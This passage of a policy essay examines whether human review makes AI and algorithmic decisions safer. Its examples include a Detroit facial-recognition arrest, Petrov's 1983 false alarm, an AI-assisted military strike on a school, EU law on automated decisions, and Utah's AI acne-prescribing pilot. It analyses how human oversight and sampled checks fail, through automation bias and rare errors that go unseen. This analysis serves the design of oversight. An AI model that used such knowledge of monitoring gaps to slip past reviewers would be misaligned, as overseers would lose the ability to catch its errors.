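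A police case in Detroit shows what can go wrong. Officers arrested a man after facial recognition software matched him to a crime he hadn't committed. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said that the software alone would pick the wrong person 96% of the time. Suppose it proposes 100 matches, of which 4 are right. An officer accepts all 4 and mistakenly accepts only 10% of the other 96. That makes 13.6 accepted matches, of which

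9.6 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 71%

are wrong. Even a fairly careful reviewer can't make such a tool safe, so blaming the detective misses the larger mistake, which was to use its matches as grounds for arrest.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They point out that an engineer who steers a robot remotely is in a real loop, because the engineer receives information from the robot and sends instructions back, while an official who reads a risk score may only receive information. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions, and whether anyone has measured it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons beyond the person's control.

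These critics are right that a human signature proves very little. But most of Green's evidence concerns accuracy, so it mainly undermines the claim that people decide better. It doesn't refute other arguments for human involvement, such as the argument for a hearing. The Colorado child-protection trial, published after Green's survey, found that a well-designed combination of people and algorithms can help. Green wants an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Those requirements would probably have stopped Michigan's fraud software. They could also delay good systems, so an agency should have to publish the error rate of its existing human process too.

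### Petrov and the Minab school

The intuition in favour of human control is strongest when a decision could cause irreversible harm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one incoming American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*.

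Petrov doubted the warning because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. So he had independent information and a few minutes to use it. He didn't want to be the person who started a nuclear war, either. But he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure, and that his colleagues, who were all career soldiers, would have raised the alarm. If so, the outcome depended as much on which officer was on duty as on having a person in the loop.

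Simple arithmetic also gave reason to doubt the warning. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a warning system gives one false alarm every 10 years and that the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 50 each year. In 1,000 years there would be 100 false alarms and 20 real attacks, so only one warning in six would be real. A computer could apply this reasoning and wait for the radar, but nobody had programmed the Soviet system to do so, which makes this a good example of a person handling an exception. However, as MIT Sloan Management Review warns, it is only one case.

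The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

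Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't prove that anyone approved the strike on the school that quickly. With 50 teams working in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and the military may have prepared many of the targets before the war. Information may have mattered more than time. If the file was out of date, a person who relied on it to approve the strike had no better information about the site than the software did, and a second signature would not have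 helped. Petrov, by contrast, could check the warning against information that didn't come from the satellites.

An irreversible decision needs a second check that uses different evidence from the first, such as a photograph taken that morning. A person may be the best judge of that evidence, particularly of whether a target is worth the risk to people nearby. A machine could also compare every target with a current list of schools and hold any strike too close to one. Since bombing a school is so much worse than postponing a strike, it makes sense to require approval from both the person and the machine. This rule suits strikes on buildings, which can usually wait an hour, but not the defense of a ship under missile attack, which can't wait.

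### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Companies may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of the human review.

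Wilson and colleagues note that, because of the word "solely", people may lose these protections as soon as a company involves a human, even one who does little. This gives companies an incentive to add a human in name only. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still covers a case in which a clerk nearly always follows the score. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear how often a clerk has to disagree with the score before the article stops applying. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make it easier for companies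 to automate decisions about contracts.

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

| Paragraph | What it requires | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maker designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Nobody has to approve each decision |
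| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse | It sets an aim but no measurable result |
| 3 | Safeguards fit the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, and the maker builds them in or specifies them for the customer | A maker may leave much of the work to its customer |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for anomalies | False input data may cause no visible anomaly |
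| 4(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it |
| 4(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | Explanations can make people trust wrong advice |
| 4(d) | Overseers can ignore, override or reverse the output | Many overrides make decisions worse |
| 4(e) | Overseers can stop the system safely | A car in a busy junction may have no safe way to stop |
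| 5 | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it | National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities |

Paragraph 5 is the most specific and could do the most good. In the Detroit example, if two officers each independently accepted 10% of the 96 false matches, both would accept only about 1 of them. The share of accepted matches that are wrong would fall from 71% to about 19%. But the software proposes people who look alike, so both officers may make the same mistake. The possible exemption for police is also unfortunate, since a false match can lead to an arrest.

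Paragraph 4 requires makers to give overseers certain abilities, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers improve the decisions. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine. A regulator could ask for a trial with planted mistakes, like Anthropic's test of permission requests.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had come into force. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't have covered a case like Minab.

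### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is testing how much human review a medical AI needs by reducing that review in steps. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

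The first stage can prevent harm, but the second can only find it later. Finding harm later is acceptable for most acne creams, because patients can stop using a cream that irritates their skin. Both stages are good at exposing common errors but often miss rare ones. The table gives the chance that an error occurs at least once, if it affects patients independently at the rate shown.

| How often the error occurs | Among the first 100 patients | Among the first 500 patients |
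|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The physician also has to notice the error. A perfect record might mean the AI was right every time, or that busy physicians agreed with it too easily. Utah could check by adding a few deliberately wrong recommendations to the first stage, where a physician must approve each one, and making sure any that get approved never reach a pharmacy.

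The weekly sample can run for years, so it will eventually encounter rarer errors. How many patients are affected first depends on the share of prescriptions that physicians check. If they check a random 5%, the average number of patients who receive a particular kind of bad prescription, up to and including the first one in a sample, is

1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

This is true whether the error is common or rare, because a rare error only takes longer to reach 20 cases. If physicians recognise the error only half the time, the number is 40. A fixed number of checks also covers a smaller share of prescriptions as the service grows. Twenty checks a week cover 10% of 200 prescriptions but only 0.5% of 4,000, and at 0.5% the average is 200 patients.

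Physicians would miss some errors even if they checked everything. For example, doctors avoid certain acne creams in pregnancy, but a physician reading the record can't spot the error if the patient doesn't know she is pregnant or the AI never asks. To find such errors, the state would do better to contact patients a few weeks later, or have testers pose as patients with awkward histories. It should also repeat the first stage after any major software update, because the earlier patients used a different system.

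The pilot's best safeguard is probably the short list of topical treatments from which the AI must choose. The list leaves out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. This mostly rules out the worst outcomes, so occasional mistakes are tolerable, and patients who would have waited weeks for an appointment can start treatment sooner. The same three stages would be far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because the physicians would probably see no deaths among the first 500 patients. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and a good result with acne cream is little evidence that those renewals are safe.

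### Sorting the decisions

Whether a person should make a decision depends mostly on whether the harm is reversible, how much time there is, what information the person has that the machine lacks, and whether the question is one of fact or value.

| Decision | Can anyone undo the harm? | Time | Person's independent information | Fact or value | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an earthquake alert | Mostly | Seconds | None | Fact | The machine sends it, using thresholds that people set |
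| Shooting down a missile | No | Seconds | Little | Mostly fact | The machine fires within limits set by an officer |
| Prescribing acne cream | Mostly | Days | Little without an examination | Mostly fact | The machine prescribes, and people check samples and follow up |
| Cutting home-care hours | Partly | Weeks | A lot, from visiting | Both | The machine can grant hours, but only a person can cut them |
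| Bombing a building | No | Usually an hour or more | Whatever a fresh check finds | Both | A person and a machine must both clear it |
| Choosing how much risk justifies jail | By changing the law, but not for those already jailed | Months | Not applicable | Value | The legislature decides |

The first consideration is whether a person has time to review the decision and information independent of the system. Someone who has neither can't improve a decision by approving it, however serious a mistake would be, so they have to do their work beforehand, when they set the system's limits. If the person has both, the seriousness of the possible harm determines how much checking is justified. Which decisions should stay with people can also change. For instance, a camera in the home might give a care formula some of the information a visiting nurse gets by observation.

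People should decide questions of value even when machines are more accurate, but mostly by setting the rules. The claim that a person should decide the individual case, even if that means more errors, is most convincing for criminal punishment, where the state condemns someone as well as predicting what they will do. It is much less convincing for decisions about a loan or a skin cream.

When a decision mainly affects one person, that person could choose whether a human or a machine makes it. Someone applying for disability benefits might be told the error rate of each and choose between a machine's decision within a day and an official's within a month. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for human review, so the agency would have to offer the choice in plain language before making any cuts. This wouldn't work for bail, because a defendant would pick whichever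 of the two was more lenient, and other people would bear part of the risk.
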